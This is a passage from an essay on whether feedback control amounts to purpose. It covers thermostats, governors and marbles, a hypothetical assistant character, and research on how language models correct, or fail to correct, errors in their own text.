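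A disturbance works best when each possible goal would lead to a different reaction. Cziko imagines a Mr Smith walking down a street, either for exercise or to buy a newspaper. If he accepts a lift, he is probably not out for exercise. If he turns round on hearing that the shop has run out of papers but a machine in the other direction has some, he probably wants a newspaper. One could ask him, but Cziko notes that he may want to hide his motive or may not be aware of it. Asking Marlow is even less reliable, because its answer is more text continuing a context that describes Marlow, and so may match the system prompt even if the rest of its behaviour does not.

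Finks and similar cases can spoil this test, as they spoiled the counterfactual account. If Mr Smith is offered a lift just as he gets bad news from home, we learn little from his reaction about why he was walking. But an experimenter can disturb the same variable in several ways, and the same accident is unlikely to interfere every time. Marken points out that the test can rule out a particular purpose but can't prove that a system has no purpose, because the system may be controlling a variable that nobody has tried. A marble in a bowl also resists a push, so the test depends heavily on the fifth step and on whether the system has any sensing to cut.

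### How much error a correcting system leaves

Step three asks for a prediction, and simple arithmetic supplies one. Let e(t) be the error at step t, let k be the share of the error that the system removes at each step, and let d be a push that the disturbance adds at each step. Then

e(t+1) = (1 − k)·e(t) + d.

If the error settles at a value e, another step leaves it unchanged, so e = (1 − k)·e + d, which gives e = d/k. The error grows until the correction, k·e, equals the push, d. In the table, each system starts on its goal and d = 1.

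| k | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | steady drift |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.31 | 2.73 | 3.05 | 3.29 | settles at 4 |
| 2.2 | 1 | −0.20 | 1.24 | −0.49 | 1.59 | −0.90 | growing swings |
| −0.25 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.81 | 5.77 | 8.21 | 11.26 | runaway |

With k = 0 nothing opposes the push, and the error grows by one at each step for as long as the push lasts. The observer compares every other case with this prediction. With k = 0.25 the error still grows at first. After two steps an observer could easily mistake this system for one that doesn't correct at all, but after six steps the difference is clear.

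A larger k isn't always better. At k = 1 the system removes all of the old error at each step, so only the newest push remains. Between 1 and 2 it overshoots, but the swings die away. At exactly 2 the swings continue forever, and beyond 2 they grow. Powers found the same boundaries in a step-by-step version of his model, where one speed of correction settles the system in a single step and twice that speed makes it oscillate forever.

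The row for k = 2.2 shows the machine that misses its light. Its swings grow at every step, but it pushes back in the right direction each time, and the swings centre on d/k, here about 0.45. This answers the problem Tugby describes for this kind of failure, because the record of the swings indicates which state the system corrects toward, even if it never stays there.

A negative k means that the system adds to the error, which is positive feedback. If nothing disturbs it, the system could stay at its starting point indefinitely. But even the smallest disturbance grows, and there is no state that the system corrects toward.

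A system under a constant push d comes to rest d/k away from its goal, so an observer can mistake its resting place for the goal. Suppose a system corrects toward 20 with k = 0.25. Under a push of 1 it rests at 24, and under a push of 2 it rests at 28. An observer who varies the push can find both the goal and k. The resting place moves four units per unit of push, which gives k, and it reaches the goal of 20 when the push falls to zero. Powers dealt with the problem by measuring where each subject held the cursor before he switched the disturbance on.

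### The speed of a steam engine

Engineers know this leftover error from steam engines. An engine that drives several looms slows down when someone connects another. Watt's governor counters this with two balls on hinged arms, which the engine spins. As the engine slows, the arms drop and open a valve that lets in more steam. As it speeds up, the arms rise and close the valve. Textbooks often say the governor keeps the engine at a constant speed.

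A steam engine's governor doesn't bring the engine back to its original speed under a heavier load, as Weinberger (2025) explains in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*. The angle of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed and sets the steam valve, so the valve can stay further open for a heavier load only if the engine runs slower. The drop in speed is fairly small, because speed varies with the inverse square root of the load, but each load has its own resting speed.

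In a simplified form that Weinberger takes from Ball, the force from the steam is

P₁ = k(ω_r − ω) + b,

where ω is the engine's speed, ω_r is the "desired" speed and b is a constant. The speed stops changing when the steam's force equals the load P, which happens when ω_r − ω = (P − b)/k. This is d/k again, with the load in excess of b as the push. Engineers call this proportional control, because the correction is proportional to the present error.

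Weinberger argues that nothing inside the governor corresponds to its desired speed. The equation supports this, because raising ω_r by one and lowering b by k leaves the engine's behavior unchanged. The extrapolation that worked for the system resting at 24 doesn't identify a desired speed here, because it requires a load that counts as no disturbance, and the engine itself doesn't determine which load that is.

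He also thinks the emphasis on speed hides what the governor does best, matching steam to load. After each change of load, the two forces return to exact balance, but the speed settles at a new value. An observer could therefore describe the governor as controlling the speed loosely or the balance exactly. The difficulty of multiple goals arises even in a machine whose parts are all visible.

Cruise control removes the leftover error by making one part of its correction proportional to the present error and another proportional to the running total of past errors. As long as any error remains, the total grows and the correction strengthens, so the system can settle only when the error is zero. In the earlier example, with d = 1 and k = 0.25, we can subtract a further 0.05 times the sum of all earlier errors at each step. The error climbs to about 2.7 by the fifth step, crosses zero soon after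 the fifteenth, dips about half a unit below, and settles at zero. The total is then 20, so the correction from past errors is 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the push.

Weinberger also concludes that a system that adds up its errors must somehow register its goal internally, because it has to keep track of how far it has been from that goal. Such a system has a set point in a sense that Watt's governor does not. An observer can tell the two apart from outside by applying a steady push and waiting to see whether the error goes away.

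### A terse character and a demanding user

Suppose the housing association tells Marlow to keep its replies to about 40 words, and a user ends every message by asking for more detail. The variable is the length of the reply, and the error is the number of words above 40. Suppose each request would add 20 words to the next reply if nothing opposed it.

With no correction, the replies have 60 words, then 80, then 100, and the tenth has 240. With k = 0.25 they level off at 120 words, three times what the association asked for. A reader might conclude that Marlow has given up on being brief, although something is correcting the length at every turn. With k = 1 they stay at 60. With k = 2.2 the lengths go 60, 36, 65, 30, 72, 22, 82, 10, so Marlow seems to alternate between rambling and being rude. With k = −0.25, where each long reply encourages a longer one, the fifth reply has 204 words.

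To run the test, the observer needs to know how far the replies drift without correction, and can find out by holding the same conversation with the length instruction removed. Marlow's replies may stay short because the system controls length, or because it controls completeness and the questions happen to be easy. The user can distinguish these goals by asking for all twelve of the tenant's obligations under the lease, since a system that controls length will abridge the list, while one that controls completeness will give all twelve even if the reply runs long.

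The fifth step is harder here than it was with the cardboard strip, which hid the cursor but did not stop it drifting. Deleting Marlow's earlier replies from the context removes the only record of their length, but it also removes the long replies themselves, which may be what was making the next one long. The deletion may therefore remove the source of the drift along with the means of correcting it.

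The observer can get around this by replacing Marlow's last reply, which had 40 words, with one of 140 words and leaving everything else alone. By the equation, the next reply should be longer than it would have been by (1 − k) times 100 words. The observer runs this test with and without the instruction. If the extra 100 words add 80 to the next reply without the instruction and only 20 with it, the instruction is making the system oppose the excess. If they add 80 both times, the instruction may shorten replies in general, but it doesn't make the system correct an excess.

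The substitution may also make no difference in either condition. Each reply then depends only on the instruction and the user's latest request, so an earlier excess has no effect on the next reply. In theory, such a system gives 60 words every time, as the system with k = 1 does, but it does so without feedback, like a heater that warms a room on a timer.

Two kinds of interference are easy to overlook. If the user writes "you don't need to be brief with me", the message may cancel the goal and not just push against it. A long reply then doesn't show whether the goal existed before the message, as with the cat and the salmon. Interference can also make it look as if there is a goal when there isn't one. If the surrounding program cuts off every reply at 60 words, the length will hold steady however hard the user pushes, although neither the model nor the character has corrected anything.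 This is usually easy to catch because the replies will tend to stop mid-sentence.

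## Thermostats, marbles and the charge that the criterion is too wide

If Marlow's replies stay close to 40 words while a user keeps asking for more, something is probably correcting their length. By the feedback criterion, such correction is enough to count as purpose, and critics have mostly objected that the criterion is too wide. Thermostats meet it, and marbles that return to the bottom of a bowl seem to meet it too. A person also picks the thermostat's set point, so the goal may not be the thermostat's own. People often raise these objections together, but answering the one about marbles does not answer those about thermostats.

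### The exchange of 1950

The philosopher Richard Taylor began with the 1943 definitions. If behaviour is any change of an object relative to its surroundings, he noted, then a perfectly still object behaves whenever something moves around it, as a lighthouse does when ships go past. He also pointed out that the 1943 paper's definition of a goal depends on the word "correlation", which the paper uses once and never defines. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, and almost any outcome meets that standard. For example, if a clock's spring breaks as the noon train leaves, the clock has reached a final condition in a definite relation to another event.

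Requiring negative feedback rules out the broken clock, because no error was steering it toward noon. Taylor's other objection has held up better. He thought it hard to identify the goal of anything inanimate without tacitly bringing in human purposes. A thermostat holds the room near 20°C, but it also clicks, burns gas and wears out its contacts, and perhaps we call the temperature its goal only because we care about the temperature. Powers's disturbance test weakens this objection. An experimenter can discover that the temperature resists disturbance and the number of clicks doesn't, without knowing what anyone wants from the device.

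Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper, and they rebuked him for offering no account of purpose himself. In one of their examples, which Cziko quotes at the head of *The Engineering of Purpose*, a car follows a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down". They ask what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls were guiding it instead of a human driver.

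If a man dodges left and a car swerves left after him, the swerve is evidence of purpose whether a person or a machine is steering. A critic who grants purpose to the person but not to the machine has to cite something besides the driving.

But two cars can drive identically on this road and differently on another. If the man turned round and proved to be a stranger, a driver with a grudge against one particular person would brake, while a machine that homes on any walking figure would keep going. A machine that matched the driver in this and every other possible case would be far more complicated than a torpedo. So the example supports the claim that some machine could have a purpose better than it supports the claim that a thermostat has one.

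Taylor accepted the rebuke, and in his rejoinder he explained purpose in terms of belief and desire. He used both words broadly. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, Taylor said, even if he had never thought about it. Taylor observed that people can know what they are trying to do without watching their own behaviour, which is a difficulty for a method that works only from inputs and outputs. He also pointed out that the philosopher R. B. Perry had reviewed virtually the same thesis in 1917, with the thermostat and the steam engine governor among the examples.

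### Three beliefs for a thermostat

If a man can believe in his chair without thinking about it, it isn't obvious what else can have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to thermostats. He argued that ascribing beliefs, intentions and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what one knows about its state.

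McCarthy judged the ascription of mental qualities to a machine by whether it helps someone understand the machine's structure, predict what it will do, or repair it. He thought such ascriptions were perhaps never logically required, even for people. They are easiest to make for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know. A heating engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat. McCarthy also preferred to take mental qualities one at a time, because a definition of mind that included most human qualities would exclude machines and end the inquiry.

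The philosopher John Searle found it ridiculous to say that a thermostat has beliefs. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints his story of asking McCarthy what beliefs McCarthy's thermostat had. McCarthy told him it had three: that the room was too hot, that it was too cold, and that it was just right. Searle called this his favourite of the exaggerated claims made for the computer.

Searle's story depends on the listener laughing at the idea that a thermostat has beliefs, but the 1943 paper doesn't attribute beliefs to any machine. To use the story against the feedback criterion, a critic also needs Taylor's premise that purpose requires belief. Someone who rejects that premise can agree with Searle that thermostats have no beliefs and still hold that they have goals.

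A position between McCarthy's and Searle's comes from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He recommends treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires when doing so helps to predict it, and he calls this taking the intentional stance. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, reports how the idea applies to a thermostat, which can be said to have closed its switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be 65.

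Bennett adds a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. Saying that the animal wants food therefore groups together facts that a physiological account would leave separate. A thermostat does one thing in response to one input, and the bending of a metal strip explains every case, so saying that the thermostat wants something adds no further grouping.

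This condition comes in degrees, because a system can have more or fewer ways of reaching its goal. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) notes that some accounts (it cites the philosopher Luciano Floridi) would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent, but that most people would not. Its example of complexity is the control algorithm in modern thermostats, which keeps a total of past errors, as cruise control does. That seems to me the wrong kind of complexity, because it makes the heating smoother without giving the system a second way to warm a room. A system that also closed the blinds, asked someone to shut the window and ordered oil before a cold week would come closer to Bennett's animal.

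The feedback criterion sets no threshold on this scale. Its defenders can place the thermostat at the bottom and accept that it has a purpose, or they can require more than one reflex and give up the claim that feedback is sufficient for purpose.

### Marbles, pendulums and Nagel's repairs

Marbles raise a different problem. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, calls it the equilibrium problem and raises it against theorists such as Ernest Nagel, who define goal-directedness by plasticity and persistence. A marble seems to meet both conditions, because it reaches the bottom of its bowl from any side and returns there after a push. The bob of a pendulum behaves the same way. Nagel admitted that if such things counted, almost every process that restores an equilibrium would count, and the concept would no longer distinguish anything. Tugby, in *Teleology*, is willing to say, however,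 that the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be goal-directed.

The arithmetic of correction can't separate marbles from thermostats. Fill a shallow bowl with honey, so that the marble creeps back instead of rolling. Near the centre, the pull of the slope is proportional to the marble's distance from the bottom, so each second the marble covers about the same share of the distance that remains. If that share is a quarter, the marble obeys

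e(t+1) = 0.75·e(t) + d,

which is the earlier equation for a system that corrects with k = 0.25, with d as the push on the marble.

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing a goal-directed system be independent, meaning that the value of one at a given moment is compatible with any value of the others. He didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau tries the possible readings in turn.

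Suppose a system counts as goal-directed if any two independent variables govern it. This rightly excludes a simple pendulum. But if the bob hangs from a rubber band that stretches as the temperature changes, gravity and temperature govern it independently, and nobody would say the pendulum had gained a goal. Suppose instead that the system needs two independent restoring forces. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath, so that gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring the two forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes a standard example of a goal-directed system. Mammals keep their blood at about 90% water because the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it, and each responds only to the concentration in the blood, without coordinating with the other.

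On another reading, the forces that disturb the system must be independent of the forces that restore it. This excludes marbles and pendulums, but also nearly everything else, because a working goal-directed system matches its corrections to its disturbances. Nagel therefore proposed ignoring any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was Watt's governor. When it is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the governor's arms, so the link between them comes from how the machine is built and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replied that the same is true of marbles, because nothing balances the pushes on a marble once its bowl is smashed.

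The last repair, which Bedau takes from Robert Van Gulick, requires that the causal route from disturbance to correction not be simple and direct. Bedau meets this requirement with a device that is still a pendulum. He hangs it from a balloon, powers its magnet from a distant waterfall, and lets the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge set the room's temperature, and with it the length of the rubber band.

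### Whether a marble has feedback

Bedau argues against the behavioural version of the theory. He says in a note that analogous conclusions apply to versions based on internal structure, including the 1943 paper's, but he doesn't work through them, and I doubt that the marble is as strong an objection to those versions. Strictly, the 1943 scheme excludes the marble as passive, because the push supplies its energy, but the energy test is no more reliable here than it was for Marlow.

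Whether the marble has feedback depends on what feedback is, which was not fully settled. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that critics such as Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the black-box method and the choice of the word "teleological", while both sides accepted "feedback" more or less on intuition. Taylor, for example, wrote in his paraphrase that negative feedback controls an object when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly, opposing whatever it is doing. This definition includes neither a goal nor an error. A marble climbing the side of a bowl meets a growing pull that opposes its climb, so only the word "indirectly" excludes it from the definition.

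A stricter definition would require a signal that carries the error and is separate from the force that corrects it. One can test for such a signal by trying to falsify it. Holding an ice cube against a thermostat's sensor in a warm room turns the heater on. Lifting the arms of Watt's governor by hand closes the steam valve, although the engine is running no faster. A marble has no such signal to falsify, because its position affects its motion only through the slope underneath it.

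The same definition handles the smashed bowl. Smashing the bowl removes the correcting force, whereas covering a thermostat's sensor removes only the signal and leaves the heater working. Powers likewise removed only the signal when he hid a cursor from his subjects with a strip of cardboard. The bridge pendulum also fails the definition, because the traffic count never carried any information about the position of the bob, even though a false count would change the length of the rubber band.

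Someone could fit a pendulum with a sensor that reads the bob's position and switches a magnet to centre it. This device would have a purpose by the feedback criterion. Bedau would presumably deny that it had one unless the centring did somebody some good. That is the same dispute as the one about thermostats, and it no longer concerns marbles.

### Whether a goal has to do any good

Bedau himself thinks the marble's behavior lacks value, because its return to the bottom isn't good for anything with interests of its own. A plant has such interests, and water makes it better off. Water running into a bath keeps the whirlpool at the plughole going, but it isn't good for the whirlpool.

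Bedau supports this with examples in which a marble's behavior has value. A creature's sense of balance might depend on an organ like a marble in a bowl, or people might test whether a surface is steady by putting a bowl on it and watching the marble. The marble moves as it did before, but now it serves a goal. Bedau adds that placing the marble in a larger system wouldn't be enough to have this effect, since a complex solar system can contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal.

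I don't think the comparison isolates value. The creature with the balance organ has to sense the marble and shift its body until the marble settles, which is a feedback loop with the marble as its sensor. The solar system has no such loop, so feedback explains the contrast just as well as value does. To separate the two, we need a loop that benefits nobody, such as a thermostat in a house whose owners have died that keeps the empty rooms at 20°C until the oil runs out. It makes the same corrections as when the family lived there. If a goal requires a benefit, the thermostat lost its goal when the last occupant died, though nothing in the heating system changed.

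Bedau can avoid this difficulty. He offers value only as a necessary condition, and he allows in a note that it may be enough for an appropriate person to have believed or intended that the behaviour would be of value. The thermostat then keeps its goal because its owners wanted a warm house. But this makes the goal depend on the owners' intention, and a sceptic about thermostats would already have said that the goal was the owners'.

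Value does seem to be needed to say when a system has gone wrong. A faulty thermostat that steadily corrects toward 27°C has 27°C as its goal under the feedback criterion, and it is performing well. It counts as broken only because the people in the room are too hot or the dial is set to a different temperature. Feedback alone can't identify the state that a system ought to correct toward. Bedau makes this point against the behavioural theories, and it holds against the 1943 one too.

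### Goals on loan

Whoever turned the dial set the thermostat's target of 20°C. Cziko says in *The Things We Do* that the early cyberneticians left unclear where purpose comes from, and that the index of Wiener's *Cybernetics* lists purpose only in connection with purpose tremor.

Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, sets out a distinction he traces to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose, because its maker or user gives it one. Organisms appear to have intrinsic purposes, because their own activity directs them toward growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas treats the 1943 paper as a model case of understanding organisms by analogy with artefacts, and he thinks this reverses the order of explanation. He argues that a goal must originate in an agent to whom one can ascribe it, so the purposes of artefacts presuppose agents, and a theory that starts from torpedoes can't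 explain what agents are.

Fred Dretske's *Machines, plants and animals* (1999), a paper on the origins of agency, adds that purposeful action requires a thought that controls the behaviour and so explains it. A thermostat contains something faintly like a thought, a strip that registers the temperature by bending. But the bend turns on a heater because a manufacturer mounted the strip next to a switch, so the manufacturer's thinking explains why the heating comes on when the room is cold.

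The outside origin of a thermostat's goal can't be the whole objection, though. A human body holds itself near 37°C, and nobody chose that temperature. On the biologist Ernst Mayr's account, which Nahas describes, natural selection produced the genetic program that gives organisms their goals. If a goal that comes from natural selection can be the organism's own, then an outside origin doesn't disqualify a thermostat, and the critic has to name some other difference between the two.

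Nahas answers that an agent has a way of life, made up of a great many goal-directed activities that cohere over its whole life cycle. A thermostat has only one such activity and gets nothing out of it.

A hired driver's passenger picks the destination, but her steering is still purposive, because she corrects for traffic and wrong turnings. She also has aims of her own, such as earning the fare, which explain why she took on the passenger's destination and when she would abandon it. The thermostat corrects for disturbances as she does, but it has no such further aims. So I think the objection about borrowed goals doesn't show that a thermostat's behaviour has no goal, but it does show that a full explanation of that goal has to refer to somebody else.

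### Having a purpose and being an agent

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) claims that some machines behave purposively, not that they are agents. Much of the embarrassment over thermostats comes from mistaking the first claim for the second. Even in a person, a process can pass the feedback test without being something the person does. The control of water in the blood passes, but nobody thinks a woman is doing something each time her kidneys adjust. Tugby, who counts thermostats as arguably goal-directed, similarly thinks that scientists who explain things by their functions don't imply that every goal-directed system is a purposeful agent.

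Being an agent must then take more than feedback, and writers on AI disagree about how much more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, defines an agent as a system that organises perception, state maintenance, reasoning and decision-making, action, and feedback adaptation around a task objective. This closed loop is meant to distinguish agents from single calls to a model and from fixed scripts that don't revise their behaviour as observations change. A thermostat does revise its behaviour in this way, so whether it is an agent on this definition depends on how simple a process can count as reasoning.

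Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, excludes thermostats. His definition of an agent has five required elements: perception, a standing intent, constraints on what the system may do, feedback, and an appraisal of significance, which is a judgement of what matters in the present situation and why. The appraisal has to draw on something the system retains beyond its current input, and it has to weigh how much the situation matters, which is more than testing a fixed rule. Ferreira gives the example of a rule that escalates a message because the sender is important and the calendar shows a meeting, which falls short because it uses retained information but does no such weighing.

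The thermostat fails on appraisal because it only compares the temperature with its set point. It gets partial credit for feedback because it senses the effect of its own switching but never changes how it responds based on past results.

A chatbot with no lasting memory fails in the same way. An assistant with memory across conversations and a loop of tool calls narrowly qualifies, and Ferreira's scores for the two differ only on appraisal. A lot depends on that one judgement, and he acknowledges that a score close to the boundary can decide the result and needs flagging. The paper is a theoretical proposal by one author at a company and reports no experiments.

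His scoring also gives the thermostat 22% on the elements common to all agents, the same score as a scheduled automation rule that senses no results. The totals therefore don't reflect the difference that the 1943 criterion treats as decisive, which is reasonable if the scoring and the criterion measure different things. One can consistently say that a thermostat has a purpose, that a heater on a timer has none, and that neither is an agent.

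### What a character would have to do

Suppose Marlow's replies drift back toward 40 words after a long one. This might be only a return to rest, if such conversations usually have short replies and the model's predictions fall back to that pattern. The observer can test this with a false signal. The surrounding program could add a line to the context giving the length of Marlow's last reply, and the observer could set it to 140 words when the reply had 40. If the next reply shrinks, the system is responding to a report of the error, which a marble does not do. If it doesn't shrink, the system may still be sensing length from the text itself, and the observer has to go back to swapping in a reply that is actually too long.

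A single reflex is also not enough for purpose. If an assistant apologises whenever a user types "wrong", one mechanism explains all of those apologies, as it does with a thermostat's responses. Marlow would have a stronger claim to purpose if it responded to an empty search by trying another spelling, to a locked folder by requesting access, and to a lease for the wrong house by checking the number, and these situations had nothing in common except that the user still didn't have the lease. One network computes all of these responses, but that doesn't count against Marlow. Bennett's condition would rule out purpose only if a mechanical explanation covered just the cases of seeking, and the network also computes everything else that Marlow writes.

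The demand for a goal that isn't merely lent is the hardest to meet. The housing association wrote the system prompt, and if it deletes the sentence about records, Marlow's interest in leases will presumably go too, much as turning the dial replaces a thermostat's old goal without resistance. Requiring a goal with no outside source would be too strict, since people couldn't meet that standard either. A fairer test is whether the goal fits with the system's other goals and holds up when someone pushes against it. Suppose a user tells Marlow to forget the lease and write limericks. If Marlow writes one and then asks whether the user still needs the lease, the goal has survived a small push. But the association may have told Marlow to follow up on open requests, or the developer may have trained the model to do so. In that case the goal is still lent, perhaps by someone else, and may belong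 to the model or the program more than to Marlow.

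## Correction through the character's own text

When Marlow apologizes in the middle of a reply and corrects its date for the lease from 2018 to 2019, readers see someone noticing a mistake. If a feedback loop produced the apology, the feedback was Marlow's own earlier words, which affected the words that followed.

### Why the loop has to pass through written tokens

A language model computes each token in layers, often several dozen. Each layer adjusts the numbers it receives from the layer below and passes the result up, and nothing travels back down. An error detected in a late layer therefore can't change what the early layers compute for that token.

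McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, mention a known effect in which later layers silently compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. This isn't feedback, because the later layers don't receive the result of their own compensation. They work like a heater wired to an outdoor thermometer, which turns up on cold days without measuring whether the room got warm.

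The program then picks a token. Suppose the model gave "2019" a probability of 70% and "2018" a probability of 20%, and the draw landed on "2018". The draw happens outside the network, after the computation has finished, and acts as a disturbance. In the next round, the model can still use stored results from the previous one. These may reflect the higher probability of "2019", but they predate the draw, so only the written token shows that "2018" was picked. The model can therefore compare its earlier prediction with what Marlow wrote.

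### Rereading that makes errors grow

A signal that returns to the model can also make an error larger. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports that when the sentence "Answer is A" was repeated in a model's context, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The program appends whatever the model writes to the context, so each repetition makes the next one more likely. This is positive feedback, limited only because a probability can't exceed 1. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) found that the effect was stronger for sentences that were more likely to begin with. This makes repetition a particular problem for a program that always picks the most likely token, because it keeps producing such sentences.

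Speech models behave similarly. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at the same time. The more often the researchers inserted the word "purple", which had not come up before, the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds.

Repetition raises a word's probability only up to a point. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured the probability of a repeated word at two positions after a block of repetitions. Directly after the block, the probability rose and then levelled off as the block grew. One clause later, it rose and then fell, in all 13 models. The researchers supplied the repetitions and only measured probabilities, so no model received its own output during the test, and the fall does not show a model correcting itself.

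One mistake in a model's text can lead to more, as repetition can. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, collected questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then backed it up with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. This ability to detect errors did not stop the models from making them in their original answers.

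Newer models that reason at length before answering can get stuck in the same way. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) studied failed attempts by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, at problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The researchers cut each attempt at ten equally spaced points and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. Continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but in the attempts the paper shows, the success rate dropped sharply at some point and stayed low. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) went back to the last sound step before a failure began and found that, in some cases, a fresh continuation from there reached the right answer. In those cases an unlucky continuation caused the failure, and the model seldom recovered after writing it.

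### The locked greenhouse

In fiction, it is easy to mistake a description of correction for actual correction. Suppose the model writing Inspector Hale's mystery produces "Hale tried the greenhouse door and found it locked. He went back to the kitchen and asked the cook for the key." The model wrote both the obstacle and Hale's way around it. This is a depicted correction, a description of someone noticing and correcting an error. In an operating correction, a sensed error changes what the system produces next.

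An observer can check for the second kind by editing the text. If the observer changes "locked" to "open", the model will probably have Hale walk in, so the sentence about the cook depends on the sentence about the lock, as it would not in a printed novel. But dependence alone doesn't make the correction Hale's, because nothing forced the model to lock the door. A few lines later the model may drop the key down a well to prolong the mystery, whereas a thermostat doesn't create the disturbances it corrects. If the user had asked for a comic story about a hopeless inspector, the model would have turned each recovery into a new problem. Hale's distance from the greenhouse depends on the kind of story the user requested, so it is a poor candidate for a controlled variable.

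The consistency of the story is a better example. If Hale lost an arm in chapter one and the observer has him clap his hands, the following lines may explain the clapping away or drop it. No character has to notice the inconsistency, so the text can correct it without depicting the correction.

The same edit can test Marlow's apology. The observer changes "2018" to "2019" in the unfinished reply and lets the model continue. If "sorry" appears just as often after the right date, the apology is only a habit of speech that the model picked up from its training text.

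### The same mistake under two labels

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested whether 14 open models that answer without reasoning at length first would correct planted errors, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui put each error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, changing only the label that showed whose turn it was. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrected the error in the user's message, but when the same error was in its own reply, it ended its turn without correcting it.

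Tsui calls the gap a blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the proportion by which its accuracy falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 20% of the time when it is its own has a blind spot of 75%. The 14 models tested had an average blind spot of 64.5% across 286 trivial questions, 1,313 word problems with inserted mistakes, and 448 problems with mistakes that language models had made.

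Since the models could correct the user's version, they had the knowledge to correct their own. They were like a thermostat with a working sensor that is disconnected from the heater. Appending "Wait" to the faulty reply shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average, although the word carries no information about where the error is or what the right answer would be.

Tsui traces the blind spot in self-correction to training. In most of the data sets that developers use to tune ordinary assistants, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", while in one data set built from the output of reasoning models the median was 170. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of reasoning data shrank its blind spot by 76.0%. Closed models are harder to study because most of them don't let an outsider write the start of a reply.

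A planted error is usually text that the model was unlikely to write. When the model corrects it, it may be moving toward the right answer, or it may only be returning to the sort of text it usually produces, like the marble in its bowl. Errors a model makes on its own can separate these possibilities, because they are false but are text the model was likely to write. When Tsui presented such errors to the models as if a user had written them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. This fits a system that only returns to its usual text. It also fits a system that aims at the right answer but detects its errors poorly, because the ignorance that caused a mistake can also keep the model from noticing it.

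One could plant true but unusual steps alongside the false ones, such as a valid method that the model hardly ever uses. A system that corrects toward the truth would leave the unusual steps alone, while one that drifts back to its habits would change them too.

### Reasoning in private

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, trying steps, checking them and going back. Products often hide this working from the user, but its tokens are still in the model's context, so Marlow could catch the wrong house number before the user saw it.

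Reasoning models showed little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Qwen3-14B overcame 11.7% of the errors planted in its own text with its reasoning turned off, and 84.3% with it turned on. With only "Wait" added, it overcame 86.8%. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary ones on problems that reward step-by-step computation, but less often on LogiQA2, which the paper classes as pattern matching.

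Much of the visible checking changes nothing. *First Try Matters* (2025) reports that, averaged over eight models, more than 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These figures are weaker evidence against feedback than they seem, because a thermostat set to 20°C also does nothing in a room at 20°C. The relevant cases are those in which the model's first answer is wrong.

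*REIN* (2026) proposes a method for getting models to reflect on their drafts and to abstain when unsure. In its tests, reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). If reflection were just a second attempt, made without using the draft and no better than it, about as many answers would go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Far more went from wrong to right, so reflection does push toward correct answers. However, a second attempt that was simply better than the first could produce the same imbalance without detecting any error. Hiding the draft from the model during the second attempt would show whether reading it helps.

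Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured how much each written reasoning step affects a model's answer. They stopped the reasoning after a given step, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability of its original answer. They then slightly changed the numbers in that step and recorded the probability again. They made this comparison twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. A step's score is the average size of the two differences. For example, if changing the step moves the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 with intact earlier steps, and from 0.40 to 0.10 with altered ones, the score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2 = 0.155.

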